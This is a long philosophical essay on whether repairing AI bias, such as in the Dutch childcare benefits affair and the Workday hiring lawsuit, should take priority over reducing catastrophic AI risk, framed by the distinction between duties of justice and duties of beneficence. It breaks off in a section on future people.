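# Duties of Justice and Duties of Beneficence in Weighing AI Bias against Catastrophic AI Risk

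## Two kinds of duty and the argument built on them

Moral philosophers commonly divide what people ought to do for one another into duties of justice and duties of beneficence. A duty of justice is a duty to give people what they are due, which is usually something they have a right to, such as wages from an employer or a fair hearing from a court. A duty of beneficence is a duty to help others or promote their good when they may have no right to that help, as in giving to famine relief. One argument about the priorities of artificial intelligence (AI) policy relies on this division. If unfair treatment by today's AI systems is an injustice, and preventing a future AI catastrophe is a way of doing good, then it seems that money and effort should go first to addressing the unfair treatment.

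In this argument, AI bias means that an AI system systematically disadvantages people because of their membership of a group, or in a pattern that follows group lines. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker gave the everyday examples of a sexist or ableist algorithm that turns someone down for a job or a bank loan, and a racist one that keeps a prisoner from being considered for parole. Errors that affect people at random are not bias in this sense, although they may be unjust for other reasons.

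A tail risk is a low or very uncertain probability of an extremely bad outcome, here mass death or the permanent loss of human control through AI. Many authors instead use the term existential risk, or X-risk, for a threat to end intelligent life that began on Earth or to reduce its quality permanently and drastically. The two ideas overlap, but the risk of a disaster that killed a billion people and from which humanity later recovered would be a tail risk and not an existential one.

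Different research communities work on these concerns. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024) describes AI ethics as the field that works mainly on bias, misinformation, privacy and similar problems with present systems, and AI safety as the field that works on systems capable enough to rival humanity for control. Häggström, whose own sympathies lie with AI safety, finds that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from the ethics side. His examples include a 2023 editorial in *Nature* with the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". He also advises against the usual labels of "near-term" and "long-term" issues, because many leading experts expect the critical breakthrough within years rather than decades. A catastrophe in the next ten years would kill people who are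 alive now, so the argument from justice cannot distinguish the two duties simply by whether they concern present or future people.

### The distinction from Cicero to Mill

The distinction between justice and beneficence goes back at least to 44 BC, when the Roman statesman Cicero wrote *De Officiis* (*On Duties*). He divided the virtue that holds society together into justice and the closely related virtue of charity, which he also called kindness or generosity. He held that the first duty of justice is to keep one person from harming another without provocation, and that kindness must injure nobody, stay within the giver's means and suit the recipient's worthiness. When Sulla and Caesar took property from its rightful owners and gave it to strangers, Cicero refused to call it generosity, since "nothing is generous if it is not at the same time, just". He also thought that people may choose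 whether to do a kindness but must return one they have received, which is an early form of the idea that beneficence leaves people a choice.

Cicero supports the argument from justice less than that remark suggests. He recognised two kinds of injustice, inflicting a wrong and failing to shield someone from a wrong when one could. He thought a person who stands by is as guilty as one who deserts parents or country. He therefore counted as justice much of the protection that later writers would call beneficence, at least where the harm was somebody's wrongdoing. He also did not treat the duties of justice as fixed. In his example, an advocate who has promised to appear in court may stay away if his son falls dangerously ill, and a client who complains of desertion has misunderstood what duty is.

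Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), distinguished the two kinds of duty by whether force may be used to secure them. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Adam Smith* (2022), he held that an act is beneficent only if it really improves another person's situation and requires some sacrifice from the giver, and that beneficence "is always free, it cannot be extorted by force". One of his reasons was that the mere lack of beneficence does no positive evil. A neighbour who declines to do a favour disappoints the person who hoped for it but takes nothing from them. On this reasoning, a foundation that declines to fund AI safety research does no positive evil either. The main reply to the argument begins with the different position of a company that builds the dangerous system.

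Immanuel Kant drew the contrast in terms of enforcement in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Duties of right concern outward conduct, and public law may compel people to perform them. Duties of virtue concern the ends that people adopt, and nobody can force another person to adopt an end. Kant put beneficence among the duties of virtue, which leave people some latitude in how, and how far, they act on them. *Social Beneficence* (Barrett 2022) cites the political philosopher Laura Valentini, who traces the view that justice concerns rightfully enforceable entitlements back to Kant, Mill and others.

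The version closest to present usage is in chapter 5 of John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill thought that every duty, not only a duty of justice, may be exacted from a person "as one exacts a debt", because calling an act wrong implies that the person ought to suffer for it, if not by law then by public opinion or conscience. He distinguished justice from other duties by using moralists' existing division between perfect and imperfect obligations, though he thought the terms ill-chosen. Charity is an imperfect obligation because people must practise it, but not towards any definite person or at any prescribed time. A perfect obligation gives some person a right, so each injustice involves "a wrong done, and some assignable person who is wronged", meaning a victim who could in principle be identified. Mill added that nobody has a moral right to another's generosity.

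Mill foresaw that a moralist might erase the line between justice and beneficence by claiming that mankind in general has a right to all the good anyone can do it. He answered that this claim turns beneficence into a debt, and so into justice, which leaves no distinction between the two. Anyone who wants to treat AI catastrophe as a matter of justice therefore has to name a right narrower than a right to every possible reduction in risk, and identify someone who would violate it.

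### The usual marks of a duty of justice

Later philosophers have drawn from this history a list of features that duties of justice usually have. First, these duties are directed, meaning that one party owes them to a particular person and wrongs that person by breaking them. A landlord who keeps a deposit without cause wrongs the tenant. A rich man who gives nothing to charity may act badly, but it is hard to say which of the thousands he might have helped has a complaint against him. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, follow T. M. Scanlon in placing justice within the part of morality that concerns what people owe to each other. They note that at least some beneficence falls outside it, because no particular person owes it or is owed it.

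Duties of justice are also perfect. The landlord must return the deposit every time a tenant leaves with the rent paid and the flat in order, even if he returned several last year. An imperfect duty leaves some choice of when, how and for whom to act. Both features are closely tied to the tenant's right. In the standard analysis, the tenant's claim-right to the deposit and the landlord's directed duty to return it are the same relation, described from different ends.

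Enforceability is the least reliable item on the list. Mill objected that it belongs to all duties, and Barrett gives two cases in which it fails to separate justice from beneficence. Sharing out presents fairly among children is a duty of justice, but probably nobody should enforce it. It seems quite proper, however, to force an unwilling bystander to pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond, which is a clear act of beneficence. Barrett also draws on Allen Buchanan, who pointed out that states compel people to contribute to clean air or national defence without first establishing that anybody has a moral right to these goods. David Miller, a political theorist, answers that enforceable duties of humanity exist but are rare exceptions for extreme emergencies. Even if Miller is right, averting mass death would be among those exceptions if anything is. So the fact that a government may tax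 people to pay for AI safety research does not show which kind of duty it is carrying out.

The last feature appears only after a duty has been broken. A broken duty of justice becomes a duty of rectification, which covers restitution, compensation, correction of records and apology. Aristotle treated rectification, together with fair distribution, as the business of justice in its narrower sense. Schmidt and Barrett add that justice may require the wrongdoer in particular to compensate the victim, in which case payment by a third party would not discharge the duty. With beneficence, it usually does not matter who supplies the food as long as the hungry person eats. Beneficence also does not require people to make up for past failures to give. Someone who gave nothing last year ought to give this year, but owes no back payment to any of the strangers who went without.

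All of this concerns the form of the duties. Philosophers disagree about whether that form also determines their stringency, meaning how much it takes to outweigh them.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument from justice runs as follows.

1. Biased treatment by deployed AI systems is an injustice, which those responsible must stop and repair.
2. Lowering the chance of an AI catastrophe is a duty of beneficence.
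3. Duties of justice are more stringent than duties of beneficence.
4. So where the two compete, stopping and repairing bias comes first.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on how one reads the claim about stringency. On a strict reading, no amount of good can outweigh a duty of justice, so the conclusion follows immediately. On a looser reading, a duty of justice is only harder to outweigh than a duty of beneficence with similar stakes. The conclusion then needs the further premise that the stakes of catastrophe, adjusted for its probability, are not large enough to make up the difference. The looser reading is much easier to believe, so defenders of the argument have to address how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be.

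The second premise also has to mean more than its wording suggests, namely that lowering the risk is *only* a duty of beneficence. If someone also owes it to other people, as a matter of justice, not to expose them to catastrophe, then there are claims of justice on both sides, and ranking justice above beneficence cannot decide between them. The conclusion also matters only when a government lacks the resources to both repair the wrong and reduce the risk, since otherwise it does not have to choose which comes first.

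### Who holds which premise

The four-line argument is a reconstruction that draws on different writers, some of whom reject its conclusion and most of whom were discussing something else.

The nearest thing to a source is *AI and the falling sky* (2024), by five bioethicists, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues. They object that existential risk draws headlines and "diverts attention" from present threats, including algorithmic bias in medicine, criminal justice, hiring and education. They also object that the technology leaders who warn of this risk have a financial interest in the industry. They want a "just transition" to societies in which AI plays a central part, with risks and benefits spread fairly and particular care for historically disadvantaged groups. In a companion post, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, they call for a focus "not just on AI safety but on AI justice", a phrase they quote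 from someone else. The title of a later comment, *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024), also presents justice as a present concern.

Jecker and her co-authors clearly hold the first half of premise 1, that biased treatment is unjust. They are less definite about repair. They ask for robust governance and a fair transition, but do not work out what a wrongdoer owes to people a biased system has already harmed.

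Jecker and colleagues offer one useful consideration on the second premise, in reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, who had compared people who work to protect the far future with abolitionists and feminists, whom later generations thank. They argue that the comparison fails because, if AI ends humanity first, the people who never come to exist "are not wronged by never having existed". If that is right, nobody can have a duty of justice to those possible people to bring them into existence. This reasoning does not apply to the living people whom a catastrophe would kill. Jecker and colleagues also leave open whether favouring existing people treats future people unfairly, which they regard as a question of justice between generations.

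They come closest to the third premise in two passages. In one, they warn that longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, can license sacrificing present people's rights and interests to prevent a prophesied extinction. In the other, they describe an African ethic of solidarity on which it may be wrong to impose sacrifices on one person to help many, and which permits some partiality towards people now alive. Both passages concern *imposing* a sacrifice, and leaving a wronged person uncompensated while spending the money elsewhere may or may not count as imposing one. The authors offer the African ethic as an example of the values a wider AI ethics could draw on, and say that a full treatment lies beyond their paper.

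Jecker and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They end by recommending a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns. They mention practical ways to lower the risk from AI, such as a culture of safety in the industry and preparation for crises, and ask that the response be in proportion to the response to nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections. They complain that existential risk gets too much attention without taking a view on which kind of duty is stronger.

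The bioethicist Tumilty (2024) makes a sharper criticism in *A Sleight of Hand*, a commentary on their paper. She accuses longtermists of a trick by which abstract and uncertain benefits for an infinite group outweigh concrete harms to people now living. Her contrast between benefits and harms fits the division between beneficence and justice rather well. But she also contrasts the uncertain with the concrete, which is a complaint about evidence. Someone who thought the two duties equally stringent could make that complaint just as forcefully.

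Schmidt and Barrett give the most orderly statement of the apparent conflict, though they do not endorse it. They write that the standard case for longtermism rests on beneficence. It appeals to the value of what might happen to vast numbers of possible people, which is not owed to anyone in particular, whereas justice is always owed to someone. They then ask why one should care so much about possible people in the far future when there are so many present injustices, and whether ongoing and historical injustice should come first. They also give reasons to think the conflict is smaller than it looks. Work on AI safety might also prevent algorithmic discrimination, and just institutions might serve the long run better than unjust ones. There may even be an undirected duty to promote justice itself. If pressing a button would end injustice in some distant country, it seems one ought to press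 it, whatever one's relation to the people there.

Schmidt and Barrett expect that one tension may persist, since it is hard to see whom humanity would treat unjustly if no future people, who are again merely possible, came to exist. They acknowledge in a note that failing to prevent extinction might also be unjust to people alive today, but doubt that this would support the enormous weight longtermists give to small reductions in risk. Their discussion gives premise 2 some support for future generations, but leaves it open to objection where the victims already exist.

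Premise 3 is the premise least specific to AI, and it has the most distinguished support. Near the start of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called justice the first virtue of social institutions and held that an injustice is tolerable only when it is needed to avoid a greater one, though he immediately added that he had surely put this too strongly. Pablo Gilabert, writing on how to distinguish justice from beneficence, says that any good account of justice must explain why its demands normally override others. Valentini reports that philosophers typically regard principles of justice as particularly stringent. Barrett collects these statements to criticize them, because he thinks political philosophers have assumed the priority of justice without showing it. Mill granted that the feeling of justice is far more imperative than the feeling attached to ordinary expediency, but even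 he made an exception for extreme cases of expediency.

### A ministry with one spare budget

A simple case helps test the premises. A ministry uses an AI model to look for fraud in a family benefit. The model flags families from one ethnic minority far more often than other families with similar records, and because of these flags the ministry wrongly cuts off the benefits of 10,000 families. The ministry now has enough spare money either to repay the families what they lost or to fund research that would lower by one in a million the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive, but not both.

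The families' claim has nearly every mark of a claim of justice. The ministry can name them and calculate exactly what each has lost. The ministry itself took money they had a legal right to, and it treated them worse than others whose claims were no greater. Mill's list of injustices includes both taking what legally belongs to a person and partiality where rights are at stake.

The research has hardly any of these marks. In expectation it averts 8,000 deaths, which is 8 billion deaths multiplied by a one-in-a-million chance of preventing them. That figure is an average over possibilities, and no particular group of 8,000 people would be saved. The research will almost certainly make no difference to whether anyone dies in a catastrophe, but there is a very small chance that it will save everyone. It lowers the risk of dying this way by one in a million for each person on Earth, including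 the members of the 10,000 families.

Some features of the case are meant to exclude other disputes. Everyone at risk is already alive, so the case does not depend on what anyone owes to people who may never exist. The ministry did not build the systems that might cause the catastrophe, so its position differs from that of an AI developer. No other duty affects how the ministry should spend the money, and it cannot split the money.

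Barrett describes a similar choice. A government can pay reparations to citizens who have inherited claims from unjustly deprived ancestors, or it can use the same resources to fund institutions that bring other people benefits larger by orders of magnitude. He calls it an interesting question what the government should do and declines to say that beneficence obviously wins. The ministry's families have a more direct claim than Barrett's citizens do, because they suffered the wrong themselves and the body that wronged them holds the money. But the research the ministry could fund instead offers only a tiny chance of preventing the worst thing that could happen to anyone, while the institutions in Barrett's case offer large and apparently dependable gains in welfare. Anyone who accepts the argument from justice on its strict reading must tell the ministry to repay the families, even if the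 research would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand.

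## Why biased treatment by AI is an injustice and what its victims are owed

The ministry in the last example plainly wronged the 10,000 families because, by assumption, their records were no worse than other people's and the money was theirs. Real cases seldom start with such facts. Someone notices that a system turns down one group more often than another, and showing that the system has wronged anybody takes further work.

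### Disparity, unequal error and discrimination

A statistical disparity is a difference in how often a system selects people from different groups. An unequal error rate is a difference in how often the system is wrong about them. Wrongful discrimination is treatment that wrongs a person because of, or in connection with, the group they belong to. Reports of AI bias often infer wrongful discrimination from selection or error rates. A small calculation shows why that inference needs further support.

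Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. Of these, 400 from A and 200 from B contain a mistake, perhaps because people in A more often work irregular hours, which makes the form harder to fill in. A model flags 75% of the faulty applications in each group, and 60% of its flags are correct in each group. It therefore flags 500 applications from A, 300 of them correctly, and 250 from B, 150 of them correctly. The model also wrongly flags 200 of A's 600 correct applications (33%), but only 100 of B's 800 (12.5%). A family in A that fills in the form correctly is thus nearly three times as likely to face an investigation as a family in B that does so, even though a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups.

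This would happen with other numbers too. Let p be the share of applications that are faulty, v the share of flags that are correct, and d the share of faulty applications that the model flags. The share of correct applications that it wrongly flags is then

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × d

If v and d are the same in both groups, this rate must be higher in the group where p is higher. The office could equalise it only by accepting that a flag is weaker evidence against one group than the other, or that the model misses more mistakes in one of them. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova drew attention to this relation in 2017, during a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants, and its developer had answered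 that a given score indicated the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, conclude from such results that technical fixes alone cannot resolve algorithmic bias, because someone has to make a moral judgment about which kind of fairness matters. They also argue that people too often treat documented harms as technical imperfections when they are injustices, and that these harms should come before speculative concerns, by which they mean the debate about robot rights, not catastrophic risk. The calculation supports their first point, but it also counts against assuming that every unequal error rate is an injustice, since nobody in the example has yet done anything wrong.

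### What turns a disparity into an injustice

Philosophers often start from disrespect when explaining why discrimination is wrong. The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson holds that a decision-maker discriminates wrongfully by failing to give due weight to someone's standing as a person. This account fits an official who assumes that foreigners cheat better than it fits software, which has no opinion of anyone. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) argues more generally that accounts based on suspect intentions do not carry over easily from human decision-makers to algorithms. The complaint that someone failed to treat people as individuals is also awkward to apply, because predictive models are designed to generalise from other people's records.

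The people who build the system can still show disrespect. A team that decides to count foreign nationality as a sign of fraud has made a judgment about foreigners, even if the model does the calculation. The account has much weaker grounds for finding disrespect when nobody made such a choice and the model learned on its own that, say, a postcode predicts late payment.

On an account based on fair opportunity, biased treatment can be unjust even if no one has a bad attitude. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) develops this account through the idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place that people must pass through to reach many of the things they want. One shop with a foolish hiring rule does little damage if there are fifty other shops. But if all fifty rank applicants with the same software, anyone it marks down for no good reason may be unable to enter the trade at all. This explains why a small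 bias in a widely used system can be grave, but it fits less well with the marks of a duty of justice, because each shop can truthfully reply that it denied the applicant only one job, which makes it hard to say which of them has wronged the applicant.

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman offers a third reason, which she calls compounding injustice. A decision compounds an injustice when the reason for making someone still worse off is a wrong they have already suffered, or the effects of that wrong. *Algorithmic Pluralism* illustrates this with an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care and used past medical costs as a measure of medical need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated the Black patients as healthier. In a 2019 study of the algorithm in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues calculated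 that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Hellman's duty applies even to people who had no part in the original wrong. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) traces her reasoning to an analogy with data from Nazi medical experiments, which many scientists think it is wrong to use even though they had no part in the experiments. So a hospital cannot excuse itself by pointing out that other people caused the unequal spending.

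Much evidence is shaped by past injustice. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two ways of deciding where to send police, one that relies on historical crime data and one that relies on cameras recording offences as they happen. If unjust social conditions cause more crime in some neighbourhoods, both compound an injustice in Hellman's sense, yet only the use of historical data seems objectionable. The paper instead proposes asking whether the evidence would still support the same conclusion in a similar world without the injustice. Footage of a burglary would still be evidence of that burglary, but the old crime records would lose much of their predictive value. The health algorithm fails before this test applies, because low spending was poor evidence of good health among Black patients even in the actual world.

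Premise 1 is therefore too broad. AI bias, as the argument from justice uses the term, includes treatment that merely differs by group, and some of that wrongs nobody. The premise holds where the treatment involves disrespect, an unfair loss of opportunity, or an unjustifiable use of tainted evidence. The best-documented European case has elements of all three.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

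The Dutch state refunds part of what parents pay for childcare, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and reclaims any excess later. In 2013 the tax authority began using a risk classification model to pick out applications that might be wrong. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), the developers compared past correct applications with incorrect ones and derived several dozen risk factors, including "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", each worth a number of points. Applications with the highest totals went to an official, who could not see why the total was high.

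The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. This is hard to accept, because if two applications are identical except that one applicant is not a Dutch citizen, and that applicant gets the higher score, the model has treated the two applicants differently because of nationality.

After a high score, the authority immediately suspended payments, and it could reclaim everything it had paid because of a missing signature. If it had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, it recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, which ruled out repayment in instalments. Families ended up with debts of tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

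The Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) measured the disparity in *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?* (2022), using data on everyone who received the benefit in 2014 or 2018. The table shows how many times as often each measure affected parents of foreign origin as parents of Dutch origin.

| Measure | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
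| Selection by the risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection by a rule that picked out high benefit payments | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Fraud investigations aimed at childcare providers | 16.10 | (ended in 2018) |
| Routine checks before the final award | 1.6 | 1.19 |
| "Deliberate intent or gross negligence" label | 6.99 | 5.08 |

The comparison suggests that the algorithm was only part of the problem. A simple rule about the size of the payment produced a ratio of 5.60 without referring to nationality, and officials' own investigations produced a ratio twice the model's. The figures also do not show how many parents in each group had made mistakes. The institute therefore found a *presumption* of indirect discrimination, which means the tax authority has to prove in each case that it had a legitimate aim and used suitable and necessary means.

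Other evidence of disrespect is more direct. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, the Dutch tax office investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Civil servants called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that an internal investigation into a separate fraud blacklist found that managers had told tax staff to treat nationality and appearance as signs of risk. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million over the benefits data and called its handling of dual nationality "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", as quoted in IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

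The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, shortly after promising at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 victims, as the state secretary for finance told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). About 60% of them received the €30,000 minimum, and the average was about €40,400. The operation had cost roughly €6.9 billion by then, including a little over €1.7 billion in compensation under the minimum scheme and the individual assessments.

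Compensation has also been very slow. Courts had set the recovery agency 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them. Many parents lost more than the standard payment covers, and by June 2026 more than 20,000 had claimed for further damage. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the original route for these claims would have taken another ten to twenty years, so State Secretary Sandra Palmen moved parents to faster ones, aiming to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. In September the foundation that runs one of the faster routes was closing about 300 claims a month and needed to close at least 675, Nieuws.nl reported in *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At 300 a month, the 7,250 or so claims it held in July would take two years. More people may also have a claim. *Een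 uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of parliamentary questions by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), cites a ruling published on 25 November that holds the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent.

The figure of 43,753 is the number of victims of a harsh fraud policy, and nobody knows how many of them the algorithm singled out. Parents of any nationality could qualify if the authority had stopped their benefit without looking at their case. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. Palmen rejected this because the records in question show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not how the parent responded. She refused to reassess anyone. The quick first test also wrongly turned away 14,805 parents who were later recognised as victims in the full assessment.

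### AI in hiring and the case against Workday

It is hard to separate the effect of origin from everything that goes with it in the Dutch figures, but experiments can do this. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned names to signal sex and race, so comparable candidates differed only in their apparent sex and race. The models gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones, and the researchers estimated that this could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Those models are now well out of date, and no real applicant lost a job in the experiment. But the random assignment rules out the innocent explanation that the groups had different qualifications.

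Having a person make the final choice, as employers often reply that they do, may not prevent biased hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they had no AI or unbiased AI. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

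*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American lawsuit over AI bias in hiring. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that its screening tools kept him out of more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers who use its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

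On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes that Mobley wants for race, sex, age and disability. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It points out that two different companies built the features at issue and that each customer turns them on and configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

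Mobley relies on the American doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private applicants can still sue, and they may also use state law. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to drop the California claims against Workday, which has its headquarters in the state, as Law360 reported in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026 employers in Connecticut have been unable to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of AI.

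Rules that depend on inspection have done less well. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day. When the state comptroller's auditors checked enforcement in December 2025, they found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one. Dutch law is stronger on paper, because a large or persistent disparity is enough to shift the burden of proof. But in November 2024 the data protection authority found that the student finance agency had also used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud, as DataGuidance reported in *Netherlands*. In May 2026 a state commission urged the government to stop large-scale data profiling for fraud, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

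### What each remedy repairs, and who owes it

Rectification takes several forms because a wrong can do several kinds of damage. Restitution returns what the wrongdoer took, such as the benefits that the Dutch authority wrongly reclaimed. Compensation provides money for what cannot be returned, such as a home or three years of a career. Correcting a record prevents further damage, since a parent who remains on a list of suspected fraudsters may be accused again the next time they deal with the state. An apology addresses the insult by withdrawing the public judgment that these people were cheats, which money alone cannot do.

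Sometimes correcting the record gives victims most of what they are owed. In 2020 British officials used an algorithm to award grades in place of cancelled exams. As *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) recounts, it tended to lower grades at state schools and raise them at private schools, compared with teachers' assessments. After days of protest the government went back to the teachers' grades. This was easy to do and gave most pupils the grades they should have had, but it could not help anyone whose university place had already gone to someone else.

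Amnesty objects that the Dutch scheme does not compensate victims for discrimination. Suppose a Dutch family and a Ghanaian family lost the same amount, and the authority picked out the Ghanaian family partly because of its nationality. Both receive €30,000, so the Ghanaian family gets nothing for the additional wrong it suffered. Amnesty therefore asked for separate compensation for the discrimination itself.

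It is fairly easy to say who owes all this in the Dutch case, because the state wrote the harsh rules, built the model and collected the money. In hiring, these roles are split between the vendor and the employer. The vendor chooses the design and is the only party that can test it across thousands of employers. The employer decides whether to switch a feature on and how much to rely on it. Workday is right that it rejected nobody, but it may still owe something, particularly if recruiters tend to follow a biased ranking. Employers that did not understand the product are still responsible, because they chose to let it sort people's applications anyway.

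*Fuck the Algorithm* argues that one has to identify the causes of discrimination before one can prevent it or make reparation for it. This is sound for prevention, but making it a condition of compensation would be hard on victims, who usually cannot see inside the system. Courts already apply joint and several liability to harms caused by more than one party. The victim can recover the full amount from any one of the parties, who then settle their shares among themselves. Under this rule, a rejected applicant would need to show that the process discriminated, but not whether the fault lay in the vendor's training data or the employer's settings.

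Compensation should come from the wrongdoer, not simply from whoever has the money. If a charity had given each of the accused Dutch families €30,000 in 2021, they could have paid their rent, but the state would still have been holding money that belonged to them and would not have withdrawn its accusation. The charity would also have had less money for its other beneficiaries because of the state's mistake. American courts apply similar reasoning in injury cases, where a defendant traditionally cannot reduce what it owes by showing that the victim's own insurer has already paid.

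This idea is harder to apply to a government, because the €6.9 billion came out of the general budget, to which the victims themselves contribute as taxpayers. Andre Walter, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, doubts that fining a tax office means much, since the fine goes back into the budget that funds the office. Compensation at least moves the money to the people who lost it. The usual defence of charging taxpayers is that the state acted in their name and remains the same body from one government to the next, so citizens can share responsibility for its debts without being to blame for what it did.

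### Algorithmic reparation

*Algorithmic reparation* (2021), by Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang, proposes a broader remedy than lawsuits and compensation schemes, which depend on identifying particular victims. They argue that most work on fair machine learning suffers from "algorithmic idealism" because it tries to make models neutral, as though society already gave everyone an equal chance. A neutral model in an unequal society passes the inequality on. They want developers to build systems that undo this inequality, with attention to how race, sex, class and other categories combine, and to abandon any system that cannot serve that purpose. In hiring, this might mean giving extra weight to applicants from groups that the industry has long kept out, where a conventional fix would only delete race and sex from the data.

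The proposal responds to Hellman's worry and deals with harms that individual claims miss. Many people whom a biased tool rejected will never learn that it scored them, and Workday's latest filings show how heavily a defendant can rely on that. But it is doubtful whether the proposal offers reparation in the sense that the argument from justice requires. The woman who gets a job through the adjusted tool may not be the woman whom an earlier tool rejected. The burden falls largely on other applicants, who have wronged nobody, while the company that profited from the biased tool bears little of it. No one admits to anything or apologises. The scheme looks more like a fairer distribution of future opportunities, which justice may well require, but separately from repaying victims.

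Algorithmic reparation also faces a legal obstacle in the United States. Since 1991, federal law has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests by race or sex, whichever group benefits. Defenders of algorithmic reparation can answer that the law should change, but until it does, an American company that adopted the most direct version of the proposal would risk a discrimination suit.

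### Stopping and repairing

Premise 1 includes two duties, to stop the biased treatment and to repair its effects. The second can require more time and money. The tax authority removed nationality from the risk model in October 2018 and stopped using the model in 2019. It lost a tool for finding errors, though random checks can partly replace it. Repair has already taken almost six years and cost billions.

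The duty to stop also seems more stringent than the duty of repair. Every further day of biased treatment is a fresh wrong, and nobody has a right to continue it while they look for the money to make amends. A duty of repair may be hard to cancel but fairly easy to postpone, as other debts are. A court may let a debtor pay in instalments, and few people would blame a government that held back compensation for a month to deal with a flood. The creditor still keeps the claim, with interest.

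This affects the argument from justice, because stopping biased treatment seldom competes with anything AI safety needs. The ministry with one spare budget can switch off its fraud model, clear the families' names and apologise to them however it spends the money. Only repaying the families competes with the research, and repayment can most easily wait. Someone who would fund the research first can still accept that the families have been wronged and that the ministry must eventually repay them. That leaves open whether a much larger gain for other people could justify never repaying them.

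But some repairs cannot wait. A false record keeps doing harm until somebody corrects it, and a family facing eviction needs the money before the eviction. The courts tried to hurry the Dutch recovery agency by making it pay a penalty for each late decision, until the country's highest administrative court concluded in June 2026 that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. Interest can make up for money returned late, but it does much less for a child who was six when the tax office stopped the family's benefit in 2014 and is now eighteen.

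## Whether preventing an AI catastrophe is only beneficence

Even if the ministry may postpone repaying the families, the argument from justice implies that it may not write off the debt to pay for AI safety research. This conclusion depends on premise 2, which holds that lowering the risk of catastrophe is only a duty of beneficence. Companies that build dangerous systems may wrong people by exposing them to the danger. The ministry built no such systems, and neither did most of the governments, foundations and donors that could fund safety work, so premise 2 is much more plausible for them.

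### People who would never exist

Most of the people who would gain from preventing human extinction do not exist yet. Schmidt and Barrett cite an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that the expected number of future people is 10^14 even if humanity never leaves Earth, or about 10,000 for every person now alive. The ministry cannot name any of them. As Jecker and colleagues pointed out, if everyone dies, they will never exist to complain.

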